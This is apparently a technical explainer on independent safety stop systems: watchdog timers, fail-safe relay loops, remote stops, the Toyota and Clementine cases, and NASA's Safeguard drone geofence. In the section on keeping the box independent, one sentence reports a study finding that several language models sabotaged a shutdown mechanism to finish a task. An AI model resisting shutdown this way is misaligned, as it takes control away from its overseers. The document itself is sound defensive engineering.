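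### When commands stop arriving

Some watchdogs monitor a radio link instead of a computer. On a spacecraft, a command-loss timer restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If it runs out, the onboard software treats the link as broken and may switch to a spare receiver, turn the antenna towards Earth or put the spacecraft into its safe state. Operators can set the timeout to hours or days, because a silence that long may be normal.

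A system can sometimes continue its mission after losing the link. Reeves reports that if Pathfinder's receiver had failed on landing, the spacecraft could have carried out a 60-day mission by itself, including releasing its rover.

A remotely supervised vehicle needs a much shorter timeout, which the designer has to set from the gaps between messages where radio coverage along the route is worst. A command-loss timer cannot replace a watchdog on the main controller. If the timer is a program on that controller, it stops when the controller does. A working link is also weak evidence that the planner is running, since the communication task may keep answering messages after the planner has stopped.

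### Ways that designs defeat the watchdog

The simplest mistake is to send the refresh from a timer interrupt, a short routine that the hardware forces the processor to run at fixed intervals. This routine usually keeps running after ordinary tasks have stopped, so its regular refreshes are almost no evidence that the rest of the program is working.

The best-known allegation of this mistake comes from a 2013 Oklahoma trial over the fatal crash of a 2005 Toyota Camry. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the trial slides of the plaintiffs' software expert, Barr, describes an engine computer that ran 24 tasks and refreshed its watchdog from a timer interrupt. He said a single flipped bit in the operating system's memory could kill a task. One task, which he called Task X, read the accelerator pedal and calculated how far to open the throttle. If Task X died, a separate task could keep holding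 the throttle at the last value, much like the motor electronics of a shuttle whose planner has frozen.

Barr lists what happened when each task died. The watchdog caught one of the 24 deaths. Other mechanisms responded to eight more, in some cases only after the driver moved a pedal, and the remaining 15 went undetected in at least one vehicle test. The list draws on the source code and on tests by two engineers. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) identifies one of them, Arora, as Toyota's software expert at the trial. Barr also considered the watchdog in Toyota's 2005 Prius better, which suggests the weakness was avoidable.

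There is much less evidence that this weakness caused the crash. Barr thought it more likely than not that Task X had stopped running, but he could not identify a specific defect with certainty, and restarting the car would have erased the traces. A second chip was also supposed to cut the throttle if the driver pressed or released the brake after Task X stopped. Barr's explanation therefore requires that the driver was already pressing the brake when Task X stopped and never fully released it.

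Toyota blamed driver error. Koopman also testified for the plaintiffs and had not seen the source code. He reports that an earlier NASA investigation of Toyota's throttle system found no "smoking gun", but that NASA had limited time and information and did not clear the system. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. As of 2014, the company still denied that the throttle system was flawed. The jury decided the case under a civil standard of proof. Engineers can accept the criticism of the watchdog without accepting Barr's account of the crash.

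A shared clock is a less visible weakness. If one oscillator drives both the processor and the watchdog and it stops, the program stops sending refreshes, but the counter stops too, so the watchdog never times out. If the oscillator runs at half speed, the refreshes slow down and the watchdog's window lengthens to match, so the watchdog misses the fault. Sharing memory or a power supply creates similar common-cause failures. Ganssle and In Compliance both recommend a watchdog outside the main processor with its own clock. A second microcontroller, which Ganssle priced at about 50 cents, would do.

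A program may also be able to turn its own watchdog off. In 2011 Ganssle found that programs on some Texas Instruments chips could unlock the watchdog's settings as easily as lock them. On an STMicroelectronics chip, nothing could disable one of the watchdogs once it had started, but the program could still change that watchdog's other settings. People turn watchdogs off too, usually because the timer keeps interrupting their debugging. If they do this with a jumper (a removable connector on the circuit board), Ganssle advises that the watchdog should be off only while the jumper is inserted, so that losing the jumper leaves the machine protected.

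*Watchdogs*, a page in Clearpath Robotics' manual for its outdoor robots, describes software watchdogs that can stop the vehicle, pause its mission or just warn the user. Users can disable any of them with a checkbox, which is convenient for settings that depend on the site. The hardware watchdog in a shutdown box should not have such a checkbox.

The American spacecraft Clementine had no working watchdog when its computer malfunctioned on 7 May 1994. It had spent two months mapping the Moon and was on its way to the asteroid Geographos. According to NASA, the computer problem made a thruster fire until the propellant ran out. Ganssle gives the fullest account, though he cites no source. He says the computer locked up and left one or more thrusters firing. The engineers had written a time limit for the thrusters, but it was software on the same computer, so it failed too. The processor had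 a built-in watchdog, which the project left unused over the objections of the lead software designer. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes before a hardware reset worked.

*Redundant Verification of Critical Command Timing* (1997), an entry in NASA's collection of lessons from past projects, appears to describe the same accident, although its abstract does not name the spacecraft. It gives a different cause, an upload of new software that left out the patch for a defective countdown timer. It also attributes the missing watchdog to a shortage of project resources. That fits *Mission Implementation*, a chapter of an independent review by the National Academies, which concluded that the schedule had left too little time to write and fully test the flight software.

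These accounts differ on how the fault began but agree that there was no independent timer to shut off the thrusters. Ganssle blames the loss of the mission on a few missing lines of watchdog code, but he also reports the software team's view that a simple watchdog might not have caught the fault. If the countdown timer was defective but the rest of the program was still running, the program would probably have kept resetting the watchdog while the fuel drained. A separate circuit that closed the thruster valves after a maximum burn time would have stopped the burn under either account, provided it did not rely on the faulty timer.

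### A computer that is on time and wrong

Like the plain timer, the stronger kinds of watchdog don't detect a planner that sends wrong steering commands on time. If a software update swaps left and right in the shuttle's steering command, every task still reports to the supervisor, the answers to the watchdog's questions are still correct, and the refreshes still arrive in the middle of the window.

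Corrupted data can have the same effect. Barr argued that if a fault changed the Camry's stored throttle angle, the computer could not distinguish the new value from one produced by a driver pressing the pedal. Ganssle warns that no watchdog will detect a program working from corrupted data unless the corruption disturbs the program's timing.

A designer can add simple checks on the data. One of Clearpath's software watchdogs counts the points in each laser scan and triggers if, for example, someone has left the protective cover on the scanner. A timing check alone could miss this, because the scanner may still be sending messages on schedule. The planner can still make a bad decision from a full scan. To catch that, a monitor has to compare the machine's speed, position or commands with limits set independently of the planner.

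## Building the path that removes power

When a watchdog times out, the box has detected a fault but the shuttle is still moving. The box cuts the current to a relay, which is a switch that an electromagnet holds closed. A spring then pulls the relay's contacts apart, which removes power from the motor and from the coils that hold the brakes off. Stronger springs then press the brakes on. A fault anywhere along this path can prevent the stop, so designers make the path depend on as little as possible.

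### A loop that carries current while the machine moves

The simplest way to let several devices stop the shuttle is to wire them in series. Current flows from the box's battery through a contact in each device (the watchdog, the emergency buttons and the door switch) and then through the relay's coil. Each device stops the shuttle by opening its contact. A broken wire, a loose plug or a flat battery also stops it, without any code to detect the fault.

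ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft revision of a standard on safety-related control systems, calls this the de-energization principle. The machine reaches its safe state by releasing energy and needs energy to start moving.

Some designs instead energise a relay to cut power. Huang (2019), in *Redesign the Safety System of an Autonomous Formula SAE-Electric Vehicle*, describes a race car at the University of Western Australia whose safety circuit compared signals from the steering and brakes with set voltages to detect a driver taking over. If a signal was too high, the circuit energised a relay, which cut power to the motors and freed the steering wheel. A broken wire to that relay's coil would have left the motors connected, with no sign of trouble until the driver tried to take over.

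The table compares the two arrangements.

| Fault | Current flows while moving | Current flows only to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Broken wire or loose plug | Machine stops | Stop fails without warning |
| Dead supply to the stop circuit | Machine stops | Stop fails without warning |
| Short circuit across a button | Button has no effect | Machine stops unnecessarily |
| Power contact welded shut | Stop fails | Stop fails |

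The energised loop handles the most common faults safely, but not short circuits. If a door crushes a cable and two of its wires touch, current can bypass the emergency button. Many safety relays therefore run two separate circuits through each button and send brief test pulses along them. A pulse that appears on the wrong wire reveals the short.

ISO excludes machines that become hazardous when they lose energy, such as a clamp that would drop its workpiece. Some actuators, such as a cutter that severs a drone's motor wires, also need energy to stop the machine. The designer then has to store that energy close to the actuator and check regularly that it is still there.

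### Two relays and a check before every start

Relay contacts can weld together when they switch a large current. With a single relay, the shuttle would then keep driving even though the loop had opened correctly. A safety relay therefore uses two relays, K1 and K2, with their power contacts in series so that either can break the circuit.

A second relay provides lasting protection only if someone finds out when the first has failed. Each relay therefore has an extra contact that closes when the relay is off and is rigidly linked to the power contact. If the power contact welds, the link holds the extra contact open. To start the shuttle, the operator energises a third relay, K3, through the extra contacts of both K1 and K2. If K1 has welded, K2 can still stop the shuttle, but the operator cannot energise K3 to start it again.

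This check happens only when the relays switch. A shuttle that parks every night gets at least one check a day, but a machine that runs for a month without stopping could lose K1 in the first week and K2 in the third, with no check in between. Before the first trip of the day, while the shuttle is parked, the box can also test the watchdog and brakes by withholding the watchdog's refresh and confirming that both relays open and the brakes close.

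Because K1 and K2 carry the same current, one surge can weld both. ISO lists switching the two contacts in sequence as a basic safety principle. If K1 always opens first and closes last, it does all the switching under load, and K2 moves only when no current is flowing. Where sequential switching is impossible, the draft allows a current limit, such as a fuse, instead.

The draft also asks designers to minimise the delay in switching off. A common cause is the diode across a relay coil that protects nearby electronics from a voltage spike. The diode slows the decay of the coil's current, so the relay can take several times as long to open. The 20 milliseconds allowed for the relay in the earlier stopping-distance example should therefore be measured with the diode in place.

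### Removing torque and applying the brakes

The contacts can cut the motor's power either in the supply to the drive electronics or between the electronics and the motor. Many modern drives also offer safe torque off, which uses no large relay. These drives turn a motor by switching transistors on and off in a precise pattern, and safe torque off blocks the pulses that control the transistors.

Safe torque off may leave high voltage inside the drive. DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance body, therefore warns in its guidance that the function does not replace a disconnecting switch for people who work on the electrical equipment.

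A vehicle without torque also keeps rolling. If friction slows the shuttle at only 0.15 metres per second squared, it coasts for 83 metres from 5 metres per second, compared with 5 metres under braking. On a descent of 1.5%, gravity cancels the friction and the shuttle hardly slows. The brakes are therefore part of the trusted base, even though ISO 13849-1, the machinery standard for safety controls, normally stops at the contactor or valve that switches the power. DGUV says this boundary makes sense only if a failed motor or brake cannot create a danger. When gravity or another outside force acts on the machine, the designer must include the brake in the analysis and may need to add a second one.

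Spring-applied brakes suit the energised loop, but they take time to close. Suppose a robot arm holds a load against gravity and its brake takes 100 milliseconds to close. If the box cuts the motor's torque and the brake's power at the same moment, the load can fall about 5 centimetres before the brake grips. Cutting the torque slightly later prevents this, but the delay timer then becomes part of the trusted base, and it must cut the torque even if the brake has not closed.

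The fault may be in the drive itself. DGUV distinguishes a drive that has exceeded a limit from one that has detected a fault in its own safety function, because parts of the faulty drive may no longer work. A box can command a controlled stop from a drive that has exceeded a limit, but with a faulty drive it is safer to assume that motor braking has failed and only the mechanical brakes still work.

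### Staying stopped until someone resets the box

If a loose plug opened the shuttle's loop, the next bump could close it again and start the shuttle moving while a technician was leaning over the motor. ISO asks designers to guard against this kind of unexpected start-up, including when power returns after a cut.

A latch keeps the power off even if the loop closes again. In a simple version, the relay feeds its own coil through one of its contacts. When the relay opens, it cuts that feed, and the coil stays off until a person presses a reset button that briefly supplies it by another route. The button should be where that person can see the whole danger area, and the circuit should respond only to a press followed by a release, so that a jammed button cannot reset the box after every trip. Resetting should only permit movement, with a separate command needed to start driving.

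The main controller can safely request a stop, but it should not be able to cancel one. The *SDCL*, a circuit board from the student racing team FaSTTUBe, applies this rule to an autonomous car. Its hardware watchdog supervises the program that monitors the emergency brakes, and opens the shutdown circuit if that program or its connection fails in autonomous mode. The driving system helps close the circuit when the car is first switched on and can open it in an emergency, but hard-wired logic then prevents the driving system from closing it again. A software crash cannot alter that logic, although a wiring fault could.

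### Keeping the box independent

The box needs its own power supply, clock, sensors and processor because of the common-cause failures discussed earlier. It also needs protection from the main controller, which should be able to send it a watchdog pulse and a stop request but nothing that changes the box's program, limits or latch. The box can report its status over an outbound-only data line. Changing its program should require a person to connect a cable while the vehicle is parked.

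Ordinary bugs are reason enough for this separation, but there is another. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that several language models sometimes sabotaged a software shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

Designers who separate the obvious parts can still overlook others.

| Shared part | How it can defeat the box | Remedy |
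|---|---|---|
| Signal wire from the main controller | Current leaks along it and keeps the box's electronics half alive after its own supply fails | Pass the signal across an isolator that uses light |
| Sagging battery | The box's processor misbehaves at a voltage that still holds the relay closed | Add a circuit that opens the loop at low voltage |
| Settings file | A wrong wheel diameter makes both computers underestimate the speed | Store and check the box's settings separately |
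| Data network | A faulty computer floods it, so a stop message cannot get through | Give the stop its own wire |
| Update service | A faulty or malicious update reaches both computers | Update the box by hand |
| Enclosure | Water or heat disables both computers | Mount them apart |

A relay needs a fairly high voltage to close but much less to stay closed, so a weak battery may hold it closed long after the processor beside it has become unreliable.

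The Western Australian race car shows why safety layers lose their independence. Its original design combined a programmable safety supervisor with a simple circuit that had no program and kept working if the software or its microcontroller failed. Both were built on breadboards, prototyping boards with push-in connections. Huang reports that these could easily short-circuit and left no room for more parts. Vibration could also shift the circuit's reference brake position, causing false braking.

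The team replaced both with one printed circuit board of 174 by 163 millimetres, partly to save space. Soldered connections are an improvement in a car that vibrates, but a cracked board, a failed supply or a spilled drink can now disable both layers at once. Two small printed boards with separate supplies would have kept most of the benefit but taken up more space in a car that had little.

### Three research vehicles

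Research vehicles are useful examples because their builders publish more about stop circuits than most companies do. Caroline, ZeloS and AutoRally differ in where they place the independent part of the stop.

Caroline was a Volkswagen Passat that a team from the Technical University of Braunschweig converted for the 2007 Urban Challenge, a driverless car contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Rauskolb, Berger and colleagues (2014), in *Caroline*, describe a chain of software watchdogs similar to the layered scheme in the previous section. A program on each computer restarted any process that stopped responding, a master watchdog monitored those programs, and a gateway on the car's data network monitored the master. If a whole computer froze, the system stopped the car and switched that computer off and on again.

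The gateway, the emergency buttons on the roof and the receiver for the remote stop formed one loop, which held a relay open. If any of them failed or signaled a stop, the relay closed, which had the same electrical effect as pressing the parking-brake button. Volkswagen had already built the car so that pressing this button while the car was rolling applied the main hydraulic brakes as well as the parking brake until the car stopped. At the qualifying event, both the remote control and the roof buttons stopped Caroline within the required distance.

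The loop was fail-safe except for its last step, in which the relay had to close a contact to operate the brake button. A broken wire between the relay and the button would have disabled the stop without warning. Rauskolb and colleagues also connected the emergency stop to the interface that carried ordinary steering, throttle and brake commands, so that the stop would work even if all the driving software failed. The stop then no longer depended on that software, but it shared the interface hardware with the driving system. The car could still steer along its course while braking, which is valuable on a bend, unless the steering controller had failed.

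ZeloS, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, is much smaller, at 117 centimetres long and 69 kilograms. Each of its four wheels has its own motor, steering and computer. In *ZeloS*, Bohn, Siebenrock and colleagues (2025) describe a software watchdog on the main module that orders all four wheels to stop if one reports an error or an important message arrives late. Each wheel also stops on its own if its computer no longer receives commands from the main module. This timeout matters more than the watchdog because a crash of the main module could also disable the watchdog.

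A separate layer, which Bohn and colleagues describe as independent of the first, removes torque from the motors. A person has to trigger it, using either a certified wireless emergency stop or a switch on the vehicle. If one wheel's computer froze while its motor was still driving, the software watchdog could detect that it had stopped communicating and order a stop, but the frozen computer might not carry out the order. Someone would then have to press the button quickly, because each wheel has a motor of up to 1 kilowatt, and together the motors can spin the tyres from a standstill.

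AutoRally is a one-fifth-scale truck that Georgia Tech built to study driving at the limits of grip. It weighs almost 22 kilograms and can reach 90 kilometres per hour, at which speed it has about as much kinetic energy as a 1.5-tonne car at 11. Goldfain, Drews and colleagues (2018), in *AutoRally*, describe three safety layers:

- a relay, controlled by radio, that disconnects the throttle signal
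- a switch that returns control to a human with a transmitter
- a software message that disables autonomous driving

The relay opens if the radio signal fails or the truck loses power, so it follows the energised-loop principle. However, Goldfain and colleagues state that the truck has no true emergency stop, which would disconnect power from the motor and other actuators. They say such a system would be too large and expensive, and use too much power, for the current design, but that in practice the three layers let an operator disable the truck and take over without delay.

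The relay cuts a signal, so the motor's speed controller has to respond correctly when that signal disappears. If a fault in the speed controller keeps the motor running, opening the relay won't stop it. The same signal commands the electronic rear brake, so opening the relay also removes the braking command. The front brake has its own actuator, which a human driver can still operate. These limits may be acceptable on a closed track with a trained operator, but they would be hard to justify for a vehicle of the same energy near the public.

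| | Caroline | ZeloS | AutoRally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic triggers | Watchdog gateway, failure of a device in the loop | Errors and late messages, which trigger the software stop only | Lost radio signal or power |
| Effect of the hardware stop | Applies the brakes | Removes motor torque | Disconnects the throttle signal |
| Parts that must still work | Brake-button wiring, brake electronics, brakes | Torque cut-off, and a person to trigger it | Motor's speed controller |

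A new design could combine Caroline's loop, which gives the watchdog and the buttons equal power to stop the vehicle, with a torque cut-off like that of ZeloS and spring-applied brakes. The intact loop would keep the cut-off from acting and the brakes released, so a broken wire at any point would stop the wheels.

### Stopping by radio

All three vehicles have a remote stop, because an operator often cannot reach a button on a moving machine. A remote stop that relies on receiving a stop message is useless once the vehicle is out of range. Designers therefore have the transmitter send "keep going" messages continuously, and the receiver opens the loop when they stop arriving.

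The number of missing messages the receiver tolerates sets both the delay before a trip and the rate of false trips. Suppose the transmitter sends five messages a second, or 18,000 an hour, and interference destroys 1% of them at random. A receiver that trips after two losses in a row will make about 18,000 × 0.01² = 1.8 false trips an hour. If it waits for three, the rate falls to 0.018 an hour, or one every 56 hours. The third message adds 0.2 seconds to the delay, in which the shuttle travels 1 metre. Real losses tend to come in bursts, for example behind a building, so the true rate will be higher.

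Anyone who can block the messages can also stop the vehicle. AutoRally's throttle relay, for instance, should respond to a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out others with noise, as it does to any other loss of signal. The receiver cannot safely ignore the loss, because the operator of a jammed vehicle can no longer stop it. Designers usually have to accept the false trips and make sure that stopping is tolerable wherever the vehicle goes.

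Radio commands can also be forged. On American freight trains, a device at the rear reports to the locomotive by radio and, according to SecurityWeek, can receive commands to apply the rear brakes. In July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that an attacker could forge these commands. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), the protocol relies on a checksum, a short number that the sender calculates from the message to let the receiver detect accidental errors. The calculation uses no secret, so anyone with a suitable programmable radio can produce a valid message.

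CISA says a forged command could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. An attacker cannot send the command over the internet, and as of September 2025 CISA knew of no public reports of anyone exploiting the weakness. A fix will take time because the weakness is in a shared standard. Siemens, which makes some of the devices, plans no software fix, and the Association of American Railroads is pursuing new equipment and protocols.

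The usual defence is a message authentication code. The transmitter and receiver share a secret key. For each message, the transmitter calculates a tag from the key, the message and a counter that only goes up. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tag is wrong or the counter has not advanced. The counter prevents an attacker from replaying a recorded genuine message. With a 32-bit tag, a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being correct.

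Authentication matters most for messages that allow movement. A forged stop command causes a false trip, but forged "keep going" messages could hold the loop closed after the operator's transmitter has failed. A forged reset could restart a machine with someone inside it, so the safest rule is to accept no resets by radio.

Authentication also needs software and key storage, which conflict with ISO's advice to leave unnecessary components out of the safety system. A separate receiver can handle authentication and control a single contact in the loop. A fault in the receiver might then disable the remote stop, but the watchdog and the wired buttons would still work.

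The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery has separate headings for emergency stops, for protection against corruption, and for failure of the power supply or communication network connection. An authenticated link protects against forgery but not jamming, so the designer needs a separate safeguard for each.

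## Limits on behaviour, worked through on NASA's Safeguard box for drones

A drone whose autopilot has the wrong map can fly towards an airport while its software sends every watchdog pulse on time. A limit on position catches this fault. A box with its own position sensor compares the drone's location with the area where it may fly, and cuts the motors if the drone gets too close to the edge. Because the box responds to the drone's position, it works whether the cause is a bad map, a software bug or a careless pilot. Limits on altitude and speed can catch other faults in the same way.

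NASA's Langley Research Center built a box of this kind, called Safeguard, and published its design, proofs and crash tests. Dill, Young and Hayhurst explained the reasoning in *SAFEGUARD* (2016). When an airliner crashes, people die, but a drone that crashes in an empty field may cost only money, so the main danger is that the drone leaves the field. They argue that if a highly reliable box keeps it there, the rest of the aircraft can use cheap parts that no regulator has certified.

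Many commercial drones already have a geofence, a software limit on where they may fly. It usually runs on the autopilot's processor and reads the autopilot's sensors, so one fault can disable both the autopilot and the geofence. Safeguard has its own processor, position sensors and power supply. Its outputs pass through optical isolators, which prevent signals from entering the box through the outputs during a flight.

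### Three boundaries

Before a flight, the operator loads one polygon that the drone must stay inside and any number that it must stay out of. The edge of each polygon is a hard boundary, which the drone must never cross. A drone keeps moving after its motors stop, so the box has to act before the drone reaches that edge. Safeguard repeatedly calculates ε, the greatest distance the drone could still travel if its motors lost power at that moment. The terminate boundary lies ε from the hard boundary. The warning boundary lies further away, at ρ·ε, where ρ is a number above 1 that the operator chooses.

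At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the autopilot, which can stop or turn the drone. If the drone reaches the terminate boundary anyway, Safeguard treats it as out of control and sends a second signal to a separate mechanism that ends the flight.

Both distances depend on the drone's speed and height. Ignoring air resistance, a drone flying 30 metres up at 5 metres per second falls for about 2.5 seconds and travels 12.4 metres horizontally. If ρ is 1.5, the warning comes 18.6 metres from the edge. At 2 metres per second, the distances shrink to 4.9 and 7.4 metres, so a slow drone can use more of the area than a fast one.

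Cutting power works well for a multirotor, which drops almost at once, but an aircraft with wings may glide a long way. Dill and colleagues suggest forcing a winged aircraft's ailerons to opposite extremes and its rudder hard to one side. The box then needs its own way to move those surfaces, since the autopilot may have failed.

### Locating the drone and checking the polygon

Safeguard's main position source combines a GPS receiver, an altimeter and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The inertial sensors can cover a short loss of GPS, but their errors grow with time. The designers added an optional second source for places with poor GPS reception. Early tests used Locata, a commercial network of small ground transmitters that gives a position without GPS, but only within their range.

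By the time of the 2020 crash tests, both sources used GPS. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes these tests, which prepared for a competition between small businesses flying autonomous drones. Having two GPS receivers protects against a fault in one of them, but both are vulnerable to common-cause failures. A jammer could block both, and Safeguard would end the flight. A transmitter imitating the satellites could give both the same false position, and the drone might then leave its area without triggering a shutdown.

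Even without interference, reception depends on where the antennas are. The group first mounted them on a tray low on the drone, then moved them to the upper deck, where they had a clear view of the sky. Geuther and colleagues report that this reduced position error by about 500% and altitude error by about 200%, which presumably means that the old errors were several times the new ones.

Once Safeguard has a position, it tests whether that point lies inside each polygon, using two methods:

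- Ray casting draws a line outwards from the drone in one direction and counts the polygon edges it crosses. An odd number means that the drone is inside. If the drone is in the gap of a U-shaped building, for example, a line through one arm crosses two walls, so the drone is outside the building.
- The winding number describes how far an observer at the drone's position would turn while watching someone walk once around the boundary. If the drone is inside, the observer turns through a full circle. If it is outside, the turns to the left and right cancel out.

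Each method has its own difficult cases. For example, a ray that passes exactly through a corner touches two edges at once, and a program that doesn't handle this case may miscount the crossings. Running both methods gives some protection against an error in either, but not against an error in the position or the polygon, which both methods share.

If a surveyor mistypes one corner of that polygon, even correct code will enforce the wrong boundary. The designers therefore applied the data standards that airlines use for airport and terrain maps, which cover properties such as accuracy, age and a record of every change. They aimed for the strictest of three levels of protection against corrupted data.

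### What opens the relay

Safeguard's terminate signal comes from a relay that stays closed during normal flight. Geuther and colleagues list the conditions that open it. The table adds an example of how each could cause a false trip.

| Condition | Fault it can catch | Possible false trip |
|---|---|---|
| Either position source fails | Broken receiver or antenna | The drone is safely in the middle of its area when one source drops out |
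| The two sources disagree too much | Large error in one receiver | Signals reflect off a building |
| The drone breaks an altitude limit | Runaway climb | The altitude reading is wrong |
| The drone is too close to the boundary for its speed and height | Wrong route, wind drift, failed autopilot | The drone flies fast alongside the edge |

For the last condition, Safeguard adds four distances: the calculated fall, the estimated error in the drone's position, a landing buffer that the operator sets, and a small allowance for smoothing the polygon's edges. It ignores the direction of flight, so a drone moving parallel to the boundary can also trip it. Ignoring direction makes the check more cautious, and the check still works if the drone suddenly turns.

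The list has no separate limit on speed. Speed still affects when Safeguard trips, because a faster drone needs more room to fall. Operators can also set a warning for excessive speed.

In the 2016 design, both outputs start in a "violation" state and change only when Safeguard has enough evidence that the drone complies with every limit. The drone cannot take off before then. A box that started in the "compliant" state could let a drone fly before it had a valid position or any boundaries.

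### What the proofs cover

The designers wrote exact mathematical specifications of Safeguard's main functions in PVS, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks each step. This work exposed awkward polygon shapes that the code had to handle. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, explains how much the proofs cover.

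They proved many of the smaller functions correct, including the one that decides whether a ray crosses a given edge, but they did not prove the whole ray-casting method correct. That would probably require proving the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve that does not cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. The theorem is difficult to prove even though it sounds obvious, but other people have done so with proof-checking software.

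The proofs also assume numbers of unlimited precision, but a real processor rounds them. To connect the proofs with the code, the designers gave most functions the same name in both and compared them by eye. They then ran the specification and the code on 500 polygons with 200 points each. Wherever the two disagreed about a point, they checked that it lay very close to an edge, where a rounding error could change the answer. In an earlier test, a million random points were classified correctly against one stay-in region and three stay-out regions.

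Dill and colleagues say that a complete formal assurance of Safeguard remains elusive. NASA's licensing notice goes further and describes the design as "formally verified to guarantee detection of possible perimeter violations". The more cautious account is the better guide, because the proofs assume that the position, the polygon and the model of the fall are all correct.

The team also developed the software under NASA's Class B rules, which apply to mission-critical software on spacecraft without a crew. The team had to write detailed requirements, assess the risks, and carry out extensive verification and quality checks. This process resembles civil aviation's software standard. It gives good reason to expect fewer bugs, but it does not measure how often the software will fail.

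The evidence for the hardware was much weaker. The prototypes used ordinary commercial components, and in 2016 Dill and colleagues acknowledged that several of them had no reliability estimates.

### The 2017 flights

A year later, another paper with the main title *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, described flights of an eight-rotor drone at Langley. In one series, they left Safeguard unconnected and flew the drone back and forth across the edge of a rectangular area, so that they could record every possible output without ending a flight. They found no false alarms or missed detections, and the warning came further from the edge when the drone flew faster.

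The second series took place above a street, with stay-out zones over the buildings and junctions. The flight plan sent the drone about 200 metres along the street at 8 metres per second, towards a forbidden junction. The group had programmed the autopilot to stop and back away whenever it received a warning. It did so three times. The second and third warnings came closer to the junction because the drone was approaching more slowly after backing away.

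The group then simulated a failure in which the autopilot did not respond to any commands, including Safeguard's warning, and kept flying towards the junction. When the drone reached the terminate boundary, Safeguard sent its second signal, and the drone landed without entering the forbidden zone.

The group had connected this signal to a landing function instead of a power cut to avoid damaging the aircraft. The test therefore showed that Safeguard could detect a runaway drone in time, but not that it could stop one without relying on working flight electronics. Stopping a drone without them required a device to disconnect the motors.

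### The wire-cutter unit

For the competition, Langley's engineers built a small unit that cuts the main power cable to the motors when Safeguard's relay opens. It uses a pyrotechnic cutter, which severs the cable with a small explosive charge. The cutter weighs a few ounces, and a current of 1 amp at 5 volts fires it within microseconds. The engineers had first considered a high-power relay, but one able to carry the motors' current would have been large and heavy and might have needed a big heat sink. The autopilot keeps its own power, so it can continue recording during the fall.

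The unit fits in a 3D-printed box with two switches and two lights. One switch arms or disarms it, and the other selects live or bypass mode. In bypass mode, the firing current turns on the first light instead of reaching the cutter. The second light shows that Safeguard is running and ready for arming, and goes out when Safeguard signals a trip. A camera on the drone can film the lights during a test flight.

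Bypass mode let the group test almost the whole stopping path without destroying a drone. They began with ordinary search patterns over the competition's 50 by 50 metre flight area, at speeds of 2 and 5 metres per second and heights of 15 and 30 metres. Safeguard ended none of these flights. The group then flew drones towards the boundary in three stages:

1. In six flights, a trip switched on the lamp.
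2. In two flights, a trip fired a real cutter on a wire that was not connected to anything.
3. In two flights, the cutter was on the cable that powered the motors.

The campaign totalled 48 flights and 4 hours in the air. That was enough to find a badly placed antenna, but too little flying to measure the rate of rare false trips. Even if there had been no false trips in those four hours, the true rate could still have been as high as one every 80 minutes, at 95% confidence. False trips matter more on a drone than on a shuttle, because each live one destroys or damages the aircraft.

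There is equally little evidence that the cutter is reliable. Two successful live cuts are compatible, at the same confidence, with a failure rate of up to 78%, and counting the cuts of two unconnected wires lowers this limit to 53%. The true rate is probably far lower, since laboratory tests on similar cables also went well and the group had ended flights with an earlier Safeguard prototype. But demonstrating a lower rate would take many more cutters, because each can fire only once.

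### A relay that opens and a cutter that needs current

Safeguard signals a trip by opening a circuit, like the shuttle's energised loop, but the cutter that stops the motors needs current to fire. If the cutter's battery is flat, its plug is loose or its charge is defective, the motors will keep running even if Safeguard opens the relay at the right moment. A switch left in bypass mode has the same effect.

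The ready light shows the state of Safeguard and does not reveal faults in the cutter, so it could stay on throughout a flight in which the cutter was unable to fire.

The mixture is defensible because, if the motors' power ran through an energised relay, a loose plug or a brief voltage drop could bring down a healthy drone. The cutter makes such false trips less likely but missed trips more likely. Over an empty field, this is worse for safety, because a fallen drone costs only money while a missed trip may let the drone escape. The choice is harder over people, because a falling drone is itself dangerous to them.

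Dill and colleagues listed a power failure in the termination mechanism among Safeguard's hazards. Their remedy was a proven battery that would last at least three times the expected flight. This deals with a flat battery but not with a broken wire or a faulty charge in the cutter. A designer could also pass a current through the cutter during the flight, too weak to fire it, and warn the pilot if that current stopped. A second cutter on the same cable, with its own battery and wiring, would protect against a charge that failed to fire. Both measures add weight, and a second cutter adds another way to drop the drone by accident.

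The opening relay is fail-safe only if it also opens when Safeguard loses power. If a spring holds the contacts closed and a coil has to pull them apart, they will stay closed when the power fails, just as they do when the drone is within its limits. The simplest way to check is to unplug Safeguard on the ground, in bypass mode, and see whether the lamp comes on.

### Two crashes, one of them unplanned

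The first live test used a six-rotor Tarot X6. The plan was to fly a search pattern at 30 metres and then head for the south-western boundary, where Safeguard would cut the power. Two rehearsals in bypass mode had gone well.

The pilot flew the drone manually up to 30 metres and switched to automatic flight. The drone unexpectedly shot upwards. Its autopilot then entered an emergency landing mode and began to descend without holding its position. An east wind of about 8 knots (4 metres per second) carried it towards the western boundary. The safety pilot was still trying to regain control when Safeguard tripped, the cutter fired and the drone fell inside the boundary.

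This test is the most persuasive in the series because an unscripted fault turned the planned demonstration into a real failure. The drone approached a different edge, and a watchdog might well have missed the problem because the autopilot was still running. At the moment of the cut, the drone was 39.2 metres up, sinking at about 2 metres per second and drifting at 4.2. At those rates, it would have taken 20 seconds to land and drifted 84 metres, far enough to cross the boundary. The pilot might still have recovered it, but Safeguard had to act before that could be known.

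The impact also cut Safeguard's power before it had saved the end of its recording, and the autopilot's data was incomplete too. The group estimated the landing point by extending the recorded path and studying photographs. A box that investigators will need after a crash should save its data continuously, or store enough energy to finish saving after it loses power.

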